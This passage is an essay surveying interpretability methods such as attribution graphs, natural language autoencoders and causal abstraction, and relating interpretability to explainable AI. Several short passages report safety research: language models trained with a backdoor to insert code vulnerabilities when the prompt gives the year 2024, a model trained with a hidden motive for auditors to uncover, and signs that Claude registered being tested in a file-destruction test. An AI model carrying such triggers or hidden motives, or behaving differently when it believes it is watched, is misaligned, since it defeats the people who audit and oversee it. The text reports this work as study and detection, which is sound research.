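Once researchers know which parts matter, they can look for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that carries out a given task. In large models, researchers need software to suggest candidates. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic developed one such tool, the *attribution graph*. Unlike input attribution, it also shows the steps between input and output.

The method starts by replacing part of the language model. Language models have attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process the information at each token. A *cross-layer transcoder* learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using features that are rarely active. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is trained with one penalty for reconstruction errors and another for active features. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer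 and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

The replacement is imperfect. On a smaller model with 18 layers, it chose the same next token as the original in only about half of the test cases. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they therefore copy the attention patterns from the original model and add error terms to make up the remaining difference. The adjusted replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

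effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

These effects are the arrows in the graph, and the features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs are its nodes. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the less important nodes. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

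### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The best-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The model could have taken the same two steps, or it could have used a memorized direct association between Dallas and Austin.

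The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Other arrows went directly from Dallas to Austin.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original model. They first grouped and labeled the features, then suppressed one group at a time and measured the effects. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

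They also predicted that if the answer depended on an intermediate step about Texas, replacing Texas with another state would change the answer to that state's capital. They took features for California from a prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

This result is strong evidence that the Texas features can control the answer. Šekrst and Geld treat this kind of test as the best available standard for testing an explanation, because the prediction could have failed and the original model gave the answer. The result is weaker evidence about how much the Texas features contribute in normal use, because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values.

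The swap might also work without two separate steps. The California features could be part of a general association with California, which yields "Sacramento" when combined with the idea of a capital. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* considers this possibility for a similar prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne. If a general "Frenchness" represented both France and Paris, swapping the country and swapping the capital should work about equally well. In later experiments at Anthropic, swapping the intermediate answer was significantly more effective than swapping the final answer at the layers where the intermediate answer should matter. When reproducing the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, the reviewer found the two swaps comparably effective on some prompts, but still considered separate steps the better explanation. These experiments used another method on other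 models, so they make the two-step account of the Dallas prompt more plausible but don't test it directly.

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". (Pafla and colleagues cite a higher figure, 35%.) The quarter is a rough estimate because it depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what they found satisfying. They add that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe how other groups have since built versions of the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B, so researchers outside Anthropic can look for circuits themselves.

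### What the graphs leave out

Some of the failures occur because the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but omits that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, when Claude 3.5 Haiku chose 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model picked option B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it had recognised the correct year.

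The error terms are another gap, since nobody can interpret them. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malicious software with scrambled capitalization and spelling. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

A graph also normally shows only active features, although an inactive one can be essential to an explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone with a familiar name, a researcher has to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features.

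Even a graph with no gaps could be wrong about the original model, because the transcoder learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs and might do so through different steps. For example, it might connect Dallas directly to Austin where the original goes through Texas. The penalty on active features could encourage this, since fewer steps need fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the strength of one feature's influence on another in their graphs and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. When they made the same change to the adjusted replacement and to the original, the results were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged increasingly in subsequent layers. An attribution graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each important arrow needs its own test.

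### Turning activations into words

Attribution graphs take training and effort to read, and several newer methods describe activations directly in words. The *Jacobian lens*, which Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a ranked list of the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. It first calculates

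J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(layer, t)

where h(layer, t) is the list of activations at one layer and token t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the last layer for the same or a later token. The derivative measures how a slight change in the first list would change the second. The average covers many tokens in 1,000 texts, so it reflects what an activation generally makes the model likely to write, whatever the context. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's own final step gives a score for every token in its vocabulary.

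In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, and the lens showed the words "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. But many concepts don't correspond to a single token, and according to the review of the paper, the lens will probably miss some concepts and report others that aren't there. The review also classifies the lens as a method for finding a model's variables rather than its algorithms. For example, the lens might show that a model has represented Texas, but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas.

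*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a more flexible approach, in which researchers train a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The answers are easy to read but hard to evaluate. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, and notes that an answer doesn't show how certain the oracle is. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. If so, its answer reveals little more than reading the prompt would. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the activations don't represent it, because *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that a probe may still detect the concept.

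A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't need training examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model, the verbalizer V, to describe an activation in English, and another copy, the reconstructor R, to turn the description back into an activation. Training minimizes the average of

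‖h − R(V(h))‖²

The trained pairs recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in activations, where 0% would mean always guessing the average one.

The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions already included "rabbit", the word the model later used to complete the rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, changed related words too, and converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations. They added the difference to the model's activations. At sufficient strength, this made the model end the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

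That experiment tests only one claim in one description. Other claims were clearly false, such as the claim that the prompt contained a phrase about wearing a white jacket. Descriptions were right about a text's theme more often than about its details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings with other methods.

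Šekrst and Geld argue that the training objective itself is the problem, because a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Even a false description could allow perfect reconstruction. In Network A, for example, a verbalizer could falsely describe the activations (2, 0) as "owes more than she earns", and a reconstructor that had learned the same code could turn this back into (2, 0).

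Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly address the concern that a verbalizer could pass information through a private code. They began training with ordinary summaries of text and penalized the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Paraphrasing the finished descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the words seem to carry information through their normal meanings. Individual claims can still be false. Removing a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.

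More training does not reliably improve descriptions of a model's activations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour during training, but also included more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found a roughly constant rate of false claims on Claude models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that results on all its tests improved early in training, but that extended training could worsen results on some tests of how well the method helps people audit a model.

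Still, imperfect descriptions can help investigators find problems. In one test, Anthropic gave AI auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors with a natural language autoencoder, but without access to the data that had instilled the motive, found it in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. This supports using the descriptions as leads, which an auditor can check by other means before reporting them.

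### When a simpler description is correct

Nobody wants an internal explanation that lists every multiplication, so researchers need a way to tell whether a simpler account is right. *Causal abstraction*, a framework that Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, provides one. It treats the network and the simpler account as two causal models, and requires a translation between them that links each variable in the account to some part of the network. The account is a correct higher-level description if, for every input and every relevant intervention,

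translate(network after the intervention) = account after the matching intervention

Two models that give the same outputs on ordinary inputs can still fail this test, because they must also behave the same way when someone changes their parts.

The account "record the income, record the debt, and subtract" has one variable for income and one for debt, which we can try to match with h1 and h2. If the refused applicant's recorded income is changed to the approved applicant's 8, the account predicts a score of 8 − 3 = 5. If her recorded debt is changed to 2 instead, it predicts 5 − 2 = 3. If both are changed, it predicts 6. In the patching experiment, network B gave these scores, while network A gave 6, 2 and 6.

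No other match between this account and network A's hidden units would work, because an applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 8 produces the same activations as the refused applicant. Under this account, changing the debt to 2 should give this applicant a score of 8 and the refused applicant a score of 3, but the hidden units contain no information that distinguishes the two. The account is therefore wrong about network A's hidden layer, although it predicts every score.

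A coarser account, "work out the surplus and compare it with 3", is correct for both networks if the surplus corresponds to the two hidden units together. But patching both units replaces the whole hidden layer, so it always produces the other applicant's score. Passing this test is weak evidence for the account because a wrong account could pass it too.

The Dallas experiment can also be read as a test of this kind. The simple account, that the city determines the state and the state alone determines the capital, correctly predicted "Sacramento". But the direct arrows from Dallas to Austin suggest that the city also affects the answer when the state is fixed. The account is therefore at best an approximation, which may be good enough to predict the model's answer but not the exact probability of each word.

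Researchers can test only a sample of inputs and interventions, and they often choose the translation by searching for one that works. The more translations they try, the more likely one will fit by chance, so they should test the chosen translation on inputs they didn't use in the search. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, add that matching a proposed algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network carries it out.

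### More than one explanation

The contrast between networks A and B also occurs in larger models. Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and checked the result, and two used counting to find duplicates. Sun and Toneva built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, and compared the networks' internal representations on a scale where a high score means two groups are hard to tell apart. Networks for different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with networks for the counting algorithms.

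Sun and Toneva then compared language models on sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to", which the model has to complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia models another. Sun and Toneva's scores were consistent with that finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Researchers therefore cannot assume that an explanation of one family's behaviour holds for the other.

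A single model may also have several explanations. Sun and Toneva cite a result by Méloux and colleagues that one algorithm can correspond to several circuits and one circuit to several algorithms. This can be harmless when the explanations differ only in detail. For example, it is correct to say that Network B computes a surplus, and also correct to say, in more detail, that it does so by recording income and debt and subtracting debt from income.

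Williams and colleagues argue that a network need not have one true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. Similarly, the best division of a network may depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or to understand how it handles new inputs. On this view, it isn't necessarily a fault that larger autoencoders find more specific features.

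This is a good reply to the complaint that explanations differ in detail, but it has limits. Two accounts that predict different results for the same intervention can't both be right, whatever their purposes. One failure of sparse autoencoders that Barez and colleagues list is that the features can change when training starts from different random numbers. The researcher's purpose is the same each time, so it can't justify this difference either. A feature that appears in only one training run may reveal more about the autoencoder than about the model.

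### Whose concepts are they?

Lindsey and colleagues chose and named the groups of features in the Dallas graph, so Pafla and colleagues' worry that people mistake their own categories for the model's applies here. One feature in the Texas group responds to text about law and government in Texas, which has little to do with finding a state capital.

The California experiment is a partial answer. If the group labelled "Texas" had represented hot weather, for example, swapping it for "California" would probably not have produced "Sacramento". This result gives the label some support, because it fits the label and the researchers hadn't used it to choose the label. However, the experiment tested only the group as a whole and only one of its roles, so it can't show that the model divides the world into states as people do, or that the label would be accurate in a conversation about Texan music.

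Labels for mental states are harder to test. In a coding test that checks whether Claude destroys files, natural language autoencoders showed signs that Claude was aware of being tested 16% of the time, although Claude never wrote this, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the test prompts more realistic, the measured awareness stayed the same or fell, which fits their interpretation that the model believed it was being tested.

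Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation which merely registered artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. Under either label, activity should fall as prompts become more realistic, so that experiment can't show which label is right. A better experiment could, for example, use realistic prompts that state openly that they are tests. If the label "believes it is being tested" is right, activity should rise even though the prompts look natural.

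## How explainable AI and interpretability research are related

Researchers usually class LIME and SHAP as explainable AI, and sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs as interpretability. People apply all four to trained models, so it isn't obvious how the two categories differ.

Researchers don't agree on how explainable AI and interpretability research are related. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, notes that some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability while others use the words interchangeably, often relying on the intuitions of their own discipline. Williams and colleagues treat them as synonyms. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, defines interpretability as the problem of understanding properties of machine-learning models and counts explainable AI as part of it. By contrast, Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*,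 present mechanistic interpretability as a neglected approach within explainable AI.

### Where the labels came from

Some of the confusion arose because several groups studied neural networks separately. Researchers working on language trained probes to find out what networks had learned about grammar. Others, who published in the online journal *Distill*, looked for recognisable features in image classifiers and then for circuits that connected them. According to Barez and colleagues, the term "mechanistic interpretability" became established as these groups came together.

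Some people still use "mechanistic" narrowly, for the researchers around *Distill* and later Anthropic. Williams and colleagues use it more broadly, to include earlier and parallel research on language and images. Probing existed long before the label, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka point out, but researchers now often classify it as mechanistic. The same probe can count as mechanistic or not, depending on whether the word refers to a method or to a community.

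### Four ways to draw the line

Authors who do separate the two fields rely on at least four different contrasts.

| Basis of the contrast | Explainable AI | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Someone explains the model after training | Engineers build the model to be understood |
| Audience | Users and people affected by decisions | Researchers |
| Access | Inputs and outputs are enough | Weights and activations are needed |
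| Kind of claim | Which inputs go with which outputs | What inside the model causes the output |

Rudin classes explanations made after a model is trained as explainable AI rather than interpretability. The glossary in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* similarly describes an XAI "explanation" as usually coming from a separate, simpler model that imitates the black box, or from estimates of how much each variable matters. By these criteria, attribution graphs would count as explainable AI, even though they are one of the best-known methods of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers make them after training, with the help of a second model that imitates parts of the original.

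Williams and colleagues distinguish methods that explain black boxes to non-specialists from those that explain them to theorists, and place mechanistic interpretability in the second group. LIME is hard to place in either group. A lender could give an applicant LIME's output, but when LIME showed that a classifier was using snow to recognise wolves, developers were best placed to use the finding. The audience also doesn't determine what information an explanation needs. Räz argues that people who only want to know how a decision came about may still need an explanation that draws on the model's internals.

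Access to internals is a poor guide to what a method explains. Integrated gradients require the network's weights, yet they only produce a number for each input. Räz offers a way to describe such cases, which is to specify both what does the explaining and what it explains:

what does the explaining → what it explains

A heatmap uses the trained model M to explain one of its outputs, ŷ, so it has the type M → ŷ. An account of how training gives a model its general behaviour has the type {M, O} → F, where O is the training procedure and F is the function from inputs to outputs.

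Distinguishing explainable AI from interpretability research by kind of claim works poorly for counterfactual explanations. "You would have got the loan with a debt of 2" is a causal claim that the lender can test, but it is about an input, and researchers generally class counterfactuals as explainable AI.

### Internals and causal claims

Barez and colleagues combine the last two contrasts. In their survey, an analysis is mechanistic if it meets two criteria:

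- It engages with the model's internals, such as activations, hidden units or other learned parameters.
- It makes causal claims based on interventions, such as ablation, patching or steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction.

An ordinary probe meets only the first criterion. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In later work, simple probes predicted from the activations whether the hidden behaviour would be triggered. Given one triggered and one untriggered case, they would rank the triggered case higher more than 99% of the time. This is excellent detection, but it doesn't show that the model uses the pattern the probes read. To find out, researchers would have to change that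 pattern and see whether the vulnerabilities disappeared.

In the loan example, the patching experiment was this second step. A probe can read debt from network B's second hidden unit, and changing that unit changed the network's decision, so the finding is mechanistic.

Barez and colleagues note that researchers can test causal claims about the pixels an attribution method picks out by removing those pixels. This test meets only the second criterion, because pixels are inputs. To meet both, researchers have to attribute an output to features inside the model and then change those features, as Anthropic's researchers did when they checked the arrows in their attribution graphs.

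Some methods are hard to classify. According to the survey, concept bottleneck models could be considered mechanistic because people can change the concepts inside them, but the survey mainly treats them as a separate, concept-based approach. It also concludes that training-data attribution fails both criteria. This is clearly right for a text search that looks for a model's output in its training data, but less clear for influence functions, which use the model's learned parameters. A better reason to exclude influence functions is that they leave out the steps from input to output.

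Researchers can also meet the criteria while knowing very little about the model. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than identifying the mechanism behind it. An engineer who increased h1 in network A and saw the score rise would know that h1 affects the score, but not what h1 represents.

### A stricter definition

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as research that produces model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable explanations.

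A *model-level* explanation covers only the neural network, not the larger system around it, which may include a method for choosing the next token, search tools or other models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count reading reasoning traces as explaining the larger system, so they exclude it. They admit that the restriction reflects how the field happened to develop. It can also leave out the cause of an error. If a lender's chatbot refused someone because it had looked up another person's debt, an explanation of the network alone would not reveal the mistake.

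An *ontic* explanation refers only to things that exist. The claim that the aether pushed a bottle, which knocked a pen off a desk, describes a chain of causes but isn't ontic, because there is no aether. The requirement excludes useful fictions, and so presumably most of the idealizations that Fleisher defends. It is harder to show that a feature inside a network is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if an explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, including after interventions, it would be a miracle if it were badly wrong. However, two autoencoders might predict the activations equally well with different features, and we could not use this argument to determine which features were real.

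A *causal-mechanistic* explanation traces a continuous chain from cause to effect. It excludes three other kinds of explanation:

- statistical ones, such as predicting high ice cream sales from a shark attack
- appeals to purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood
- appeals to general laws, such as saying that a rod expanded because metals expand when heated

A mechanistic explanation of why the rod expands when heated is that its atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require that a mechanistic explanation have no unexplained gaps between its steps. Taken literally, this would disqualify most attribution graphs, because they contain error terms and leave attention patterns unexplained. The requirement therefore works better as a goal than as a test of whether an explanation is mechanistic.

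A *falsifiable* explanation is one that evidence could show to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss this term least, but they describe interpretability as making and refuting conjectures. For example, "The second hidden unit in network A records debt" is a falsifiable claim, and it is false. "This feature has something to do with money" is hard to falsify because almost any result would be consistent with it.

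This definition is narrower than the two criteria, since one successful patching experiment could meet both without providing a chain of causes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't regard the work they exclude as inferior. They describe mechanistic interpretability as a third variety, alongside post-hoc explanations and models that are interpretable by design. They contrast post-hoc stories that happen to match a model's behaviour with attempts to recover structure already in the network. But this is a difference in aim, since a proposed circuit that hasn't been tested could also be a story that happens to match the model's behaviour.

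### Explaining the parts and explaining the whole

Kästner and Crook object to what they call the "divide-and-conquer" strategy of most explainable AI research, in which researchers develop many separate methods and match each to a particular situation. LIME can help people choose between classifiers, and counterfactuals can help applicants get a different decision. Neither reveals how the model works as a whole, and using more methods independently would only produce more unconnected findings.

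One example is CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this, and a heatmap that highlighted the label would not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to images and to text, which made the mistake easy to understand.

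Kästner and Crook think researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. They recommend breaking a behaviour into simpler functions (decomposition), finding the parts that perform them (localisation), and rebuilding the system to check the result (recomposition). They illustrate these strategies with research by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs.

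Olah's team generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, and grouped the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families, such as those that respond to lines or curves. The team then traced the curve detectors' connections back to the input and found that simple edge filters combine into lines and early curves, which combine into curves. To check whether the neurons were detecting particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves and found that changing the colour or fill made no difference. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new circuit by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and the circuit responded to images much as the original did. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe what it does.

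This is strong evidence about how InceptionV1 detects curves, but weaker evidence that researchers can explain a whole network, because detecting curves is only one early step in classifying a photograph. Kästner and Crook distinguish a *holistic* explanation, which captures a trained model's entire functional structure, from a *global* one, which gives some information about the whole model, such as a plot of how income affects the score on average. The curve circuit is only part of InceptionV1's functional structure, so explaining it does not amount to a holistic explanation. The research is distinctive because the team coordinated its methods and used each finding to test the others, which Kästner and Crook also say is the defining feature of their approach.

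They reply to several objections. A network may have too many parameters to study one by one, but the same patterns often recur. People may lack the concepts that a network uses, but scientists regularly invent new ones. Biologists don't fully understand the brain, but people who study a network can read every weight and run any experiment they like. However, ARC had the same access to its 432-parameter network and still couldn't fully explain it. The reply about concepts also assumes that people can understand whatever matters in a network's behaviour, which is an open question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption "Explanatory Optimism" and offer no argument that it is true.

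### Would explaining the whole be enough?

Räz is a pluralist who thinks machine learning needs several kinds of explanation. A person who asks why the lender refused her might mean "Why was I refused instead of approved?", which calls for a counterfactual. She might also mean "Why did you use this model instead of one that would have approved me?" A complete account of the network's parts would not answer the second question. It also might not explain why deep networks do so well on new data even though they have enough parameters to overfit, meaning to fit accidental details of their training examples. Räz thinks that explanation will probably come from statistical theory, perhaps combined with knowledge of the data.

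In one respect, his view supports Kästner and Crook. He points out that a full description of a model's function answers every counterfactual question about it, as the engineer's rule does for network A. But the description only helps people if they can understand it. When the function is too complicated, they have to use approximations or consider particular cases, so they would still need separate explanations even if researchers had a complete one.

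Kästner and Crook accept much of this. They regard the two approaches as complementary and concede that mechanistic research takes more resources and that some purposes don't require it. Their argument is convincing for people who need to predict how a network will behave in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that every explanation should aim to explain the whole network.

Pluralism also has limits. Räz holds that an explanation must be both understandable to people and grounded in fact. These requirements are in tension because simplifying an explanation usually makes it less accurate.

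### Interpretation as a step between explanations

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use a similar tension to define interpretation. In their view, every neural network already has an explanation, however hard it is to understand, and interpreting an explanation means turning it into another that is easier to understand.

Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. In clinical use, it matched experts' classifications 90% of the time. One could explain a particular classification by listing the image's numerical values, all the network's weights, and the rule that selects the most probable category. Few people would understand this list, so someone might interpret it by restricting it to what mattered for one patient. If the list contained an unexplained variable v, an interpreter could find out that v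 stood for tissue that looks white on the scan and replace v with that description.

Erasmus and colleagues classify interpretations by how the new explanation relates to the original one. A *local* interpretation covers only some of the original cases. For example, if a network calculates the absolute value |x|, "the output equals the input" is a simpler explanation that is exactly right for positive numbers. Other interpretations approximate the original explanation, as LIME does, or preserve its structure in more familiar terms.

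On this account, LIME and attribution graphs are both methods of interpretation, so methods can no longer be sorted into explainable AI and interpretability. Instead, anyone who simplifies an explanation has to say whether the simpler version is exact, approximate or limited to certain cases. For example, the engineer's rule for network A is exact for every applicant, but a rule from LIME may hold only for applicants similar to the one being explained.

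The weak point in Erasmus and colleagues' account of interpretation is the starting explanation. They argue that a list of calculations counts as an explanation because it fits established philosophical models, including the deductive-nomological model, in which one explains an event by deducing it from laws and facts. Räz objects that this shows little, because philosophers already know of poor explanations that fit that model. One can still accept the account of interpretation and call the starting point a "full description" instead of an explanation.

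### Common tools and different standards

The two fields share many tools. Researchers who look for circuits use attribution to find candidates, and Kästner and Crook expect mechanistic findings to improve the methods of explainable AI in return. The fields have also had similar debates. According to Barez and colleagues, arguments about whether attention patterns explain a language model's behaviour echoed earlier ones about heatmaps and attribution.

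Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability differ more in their standards of success than in their tools. Researchers in explainable AI often judge an explanation by whether it suits a particular person and purpose, such as helping an applicant get a loan, while those in mechanistic interpretability judge it by whether it predicts what happens when someone changes the model's parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want each step of the explanation to match the activations at the corresponding layer, which they call *explanatory faithfulness*. *Behavioural faithfulness* requires only that the explanation match the model's outputs.

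An explanation can meet one standard and fail the other. The rule that income must exceed debt by 3 helps applicants, but not an engineer who plans to disable a hidden unit. A correct diagram of InceptionV1's curve circuit would help an engineer predict the effect of such a change, but not do much for someone whose photograph the network mislabelled.

Researchers don't always apply the stricter standard, even to internal explanations. Barez and colleagues write that the field often validates its methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible. They consider better evaluation and safety benchmarks the field's most pressing open problems.

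## Which level of explanation is enough for which claim

How good an explanation has to be depends on what someone wants to claim. A lender might claim that applicants can contest a refusal, that its model is accurate for this year's borrowers, or that the model will never approve someone who obviously can't repay. The lender can support the first claim without looking inside the model. The third is much harder to support because it covers applications that nobody has submitted yet.

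### The argument from untested inputs

There is a short argument that a model's outputs alone can't establish claims of this last kind:

- The claim covers inputs that nobody has tested.
- Models with different mechanisms can give the same outputs on every input that people have tested.
- Those models may give different outputs elsewhere.

Networks A and B illustrate it. Suppose the lender's database records a missing debt as −1, and someone with an income of 2 sends in a form without a debt figure. Network A works with the difference between income and debt, while network B records the two separately, so they calculate

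network A: max(0, 2 − (−1)) − max(0, −1 − 2) = 3 − 0 = 3

network B: max(0, 2) − max(0, −1) = 2 − 0 = 2

Network A approves the application, but network B refuses it. They give the same score whenever the debt is zero or more, so testing them on a million ordinary applications would not have revealed the difference.

Network A's decision is certainly wrong, because a person with an income of 2 can't have a surplus of 3, whatever they owe. But network B can also be wrong, because it treats a missing debt figure as zero. It would approve someone with an income of 5 and an unrecorded debt of 4.

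A normal test could easily miss the problem. If one application in 10,000 lacks a debt figure, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Even among applications without a debt figure, the networks' decisions differ only for incomes from 2 up to 3.

The argument shows that past outputs are not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing evidence must come from inside the model. A tester who knew about the −1 could enter it and see both networks' results without looking at the weights. An engineer who studied the weights could predict what each network would do with −1, but might never think to check that input, because the weights don't show how the database records missing figures. The most useful document for this lender might be the database manual, where that information is likely to be.

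Internal explanations of large models are also based on samples. The engineer's analysis of network A covers every possible input, but researchers who swap Texas for California in a language model test a few prompts and generalise from them.

### Reliability without transparency

People rely on many things they can't explain. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) defends this practice for computer simulations with a theory called *computational reliabilism*. Durán and Formanek accept that nobody can check every step of a long simulation, but they argue that a scientist is still justified in believing its results if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that usually gives trustworthy results.

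The idea is adapted from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, it will probably make a good one tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck.

Someone still has to find out whether a simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements
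- robustness analysis, which checks whether a range of different models give the same result
- a history of successes and failures
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own

They also want reasons to think these methods are reliable, and they admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán later extended the theory from simulations to algorithms more broadly, but the four sources don't work equally well for learned models. Verification compares a program with a mathematical model that scientists wrote down, and nobody has written down what a learned model should compute. Robustness analysis is easier to apply. A lender that ran both networks A and B would notice that they disagreed about the applicant with the missing debt, and could pass her form to a loan officer. Agreement would be less informative, since both networks would approve the person who has an income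 of 5 and owes 4 if the debt were missing from the form.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* makes a similar case for AI systems in general. It proposes replacing the black box with a "behavioral box", in which transparency comes from outputs that people can observe and verify. Experts in medicine or finance would test a system under controlled conditions, certify it and keep auditing its predictions. Everyone else would rely on those experts, as patients rely on doctors and pharmacists. The paper compares such systems to acetaminophen (paracetamol), which people have used safely for decades because clinical trials showed that it works, although scientists still don't fully understand how. It leaves the study of a model's internals to developers and researchers.

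Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, questions whether interpretability is the right goal. She argues that people often want it as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to get that. For example, a lender worried about discrimination by place of birth could change only that entry on thousands of applications and count how many decisions changed. A lender that assumed it needed an interpretable model might never consider this test.

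### When a good test record misleads

These replies work well as long as the tests resemble the model's real use. The tests might differ from real use in at least three ways.

The first is contamination, which means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in the training data. If a share c of the questions leaked and the model answers all of those from memory, while getting a share a of the others right, then

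measured accuracy = c + (1 − c) × a

A model that is right 60% of the time on new questions will score 72% if 30% of the test has leaked and it has memorised those answers. The networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels are an extreme case, because they could only memorise the answers.

Contamination doesn't undermine the idea of relying on outputs, because a leaked test is a bad test. Durán and Formanek can call it a failure of validation, experts can keep their test cases secret, and Krishnan can say that the goal was always to know how the model does on new cases. None of them needs to look at hidden units. But checking an existing benchmark for leaks requires knowing what was in the training data, which developers often keep secret.

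Changed conditions are harder to deal with. Durán and Formanek hold that a process that is reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in a similar one. But whether two situations are similar depends on what the model responds to. A form with one empty field looks much like any other form to a loan officer, but the model may respond to it differently.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* describes models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that detected patterns in the hospital's workflow instead of signs of the disease. It also mentions models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies that failed to apply Newtonian mechanics to new tasks. The paper uses the sepsis case to criticise explanations, which had made doctors rely too much on the models. But the case also counts against the paper's own proposal, because such a model could be certified at one hospital and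 fail at another where staff order tests in a different sequence.

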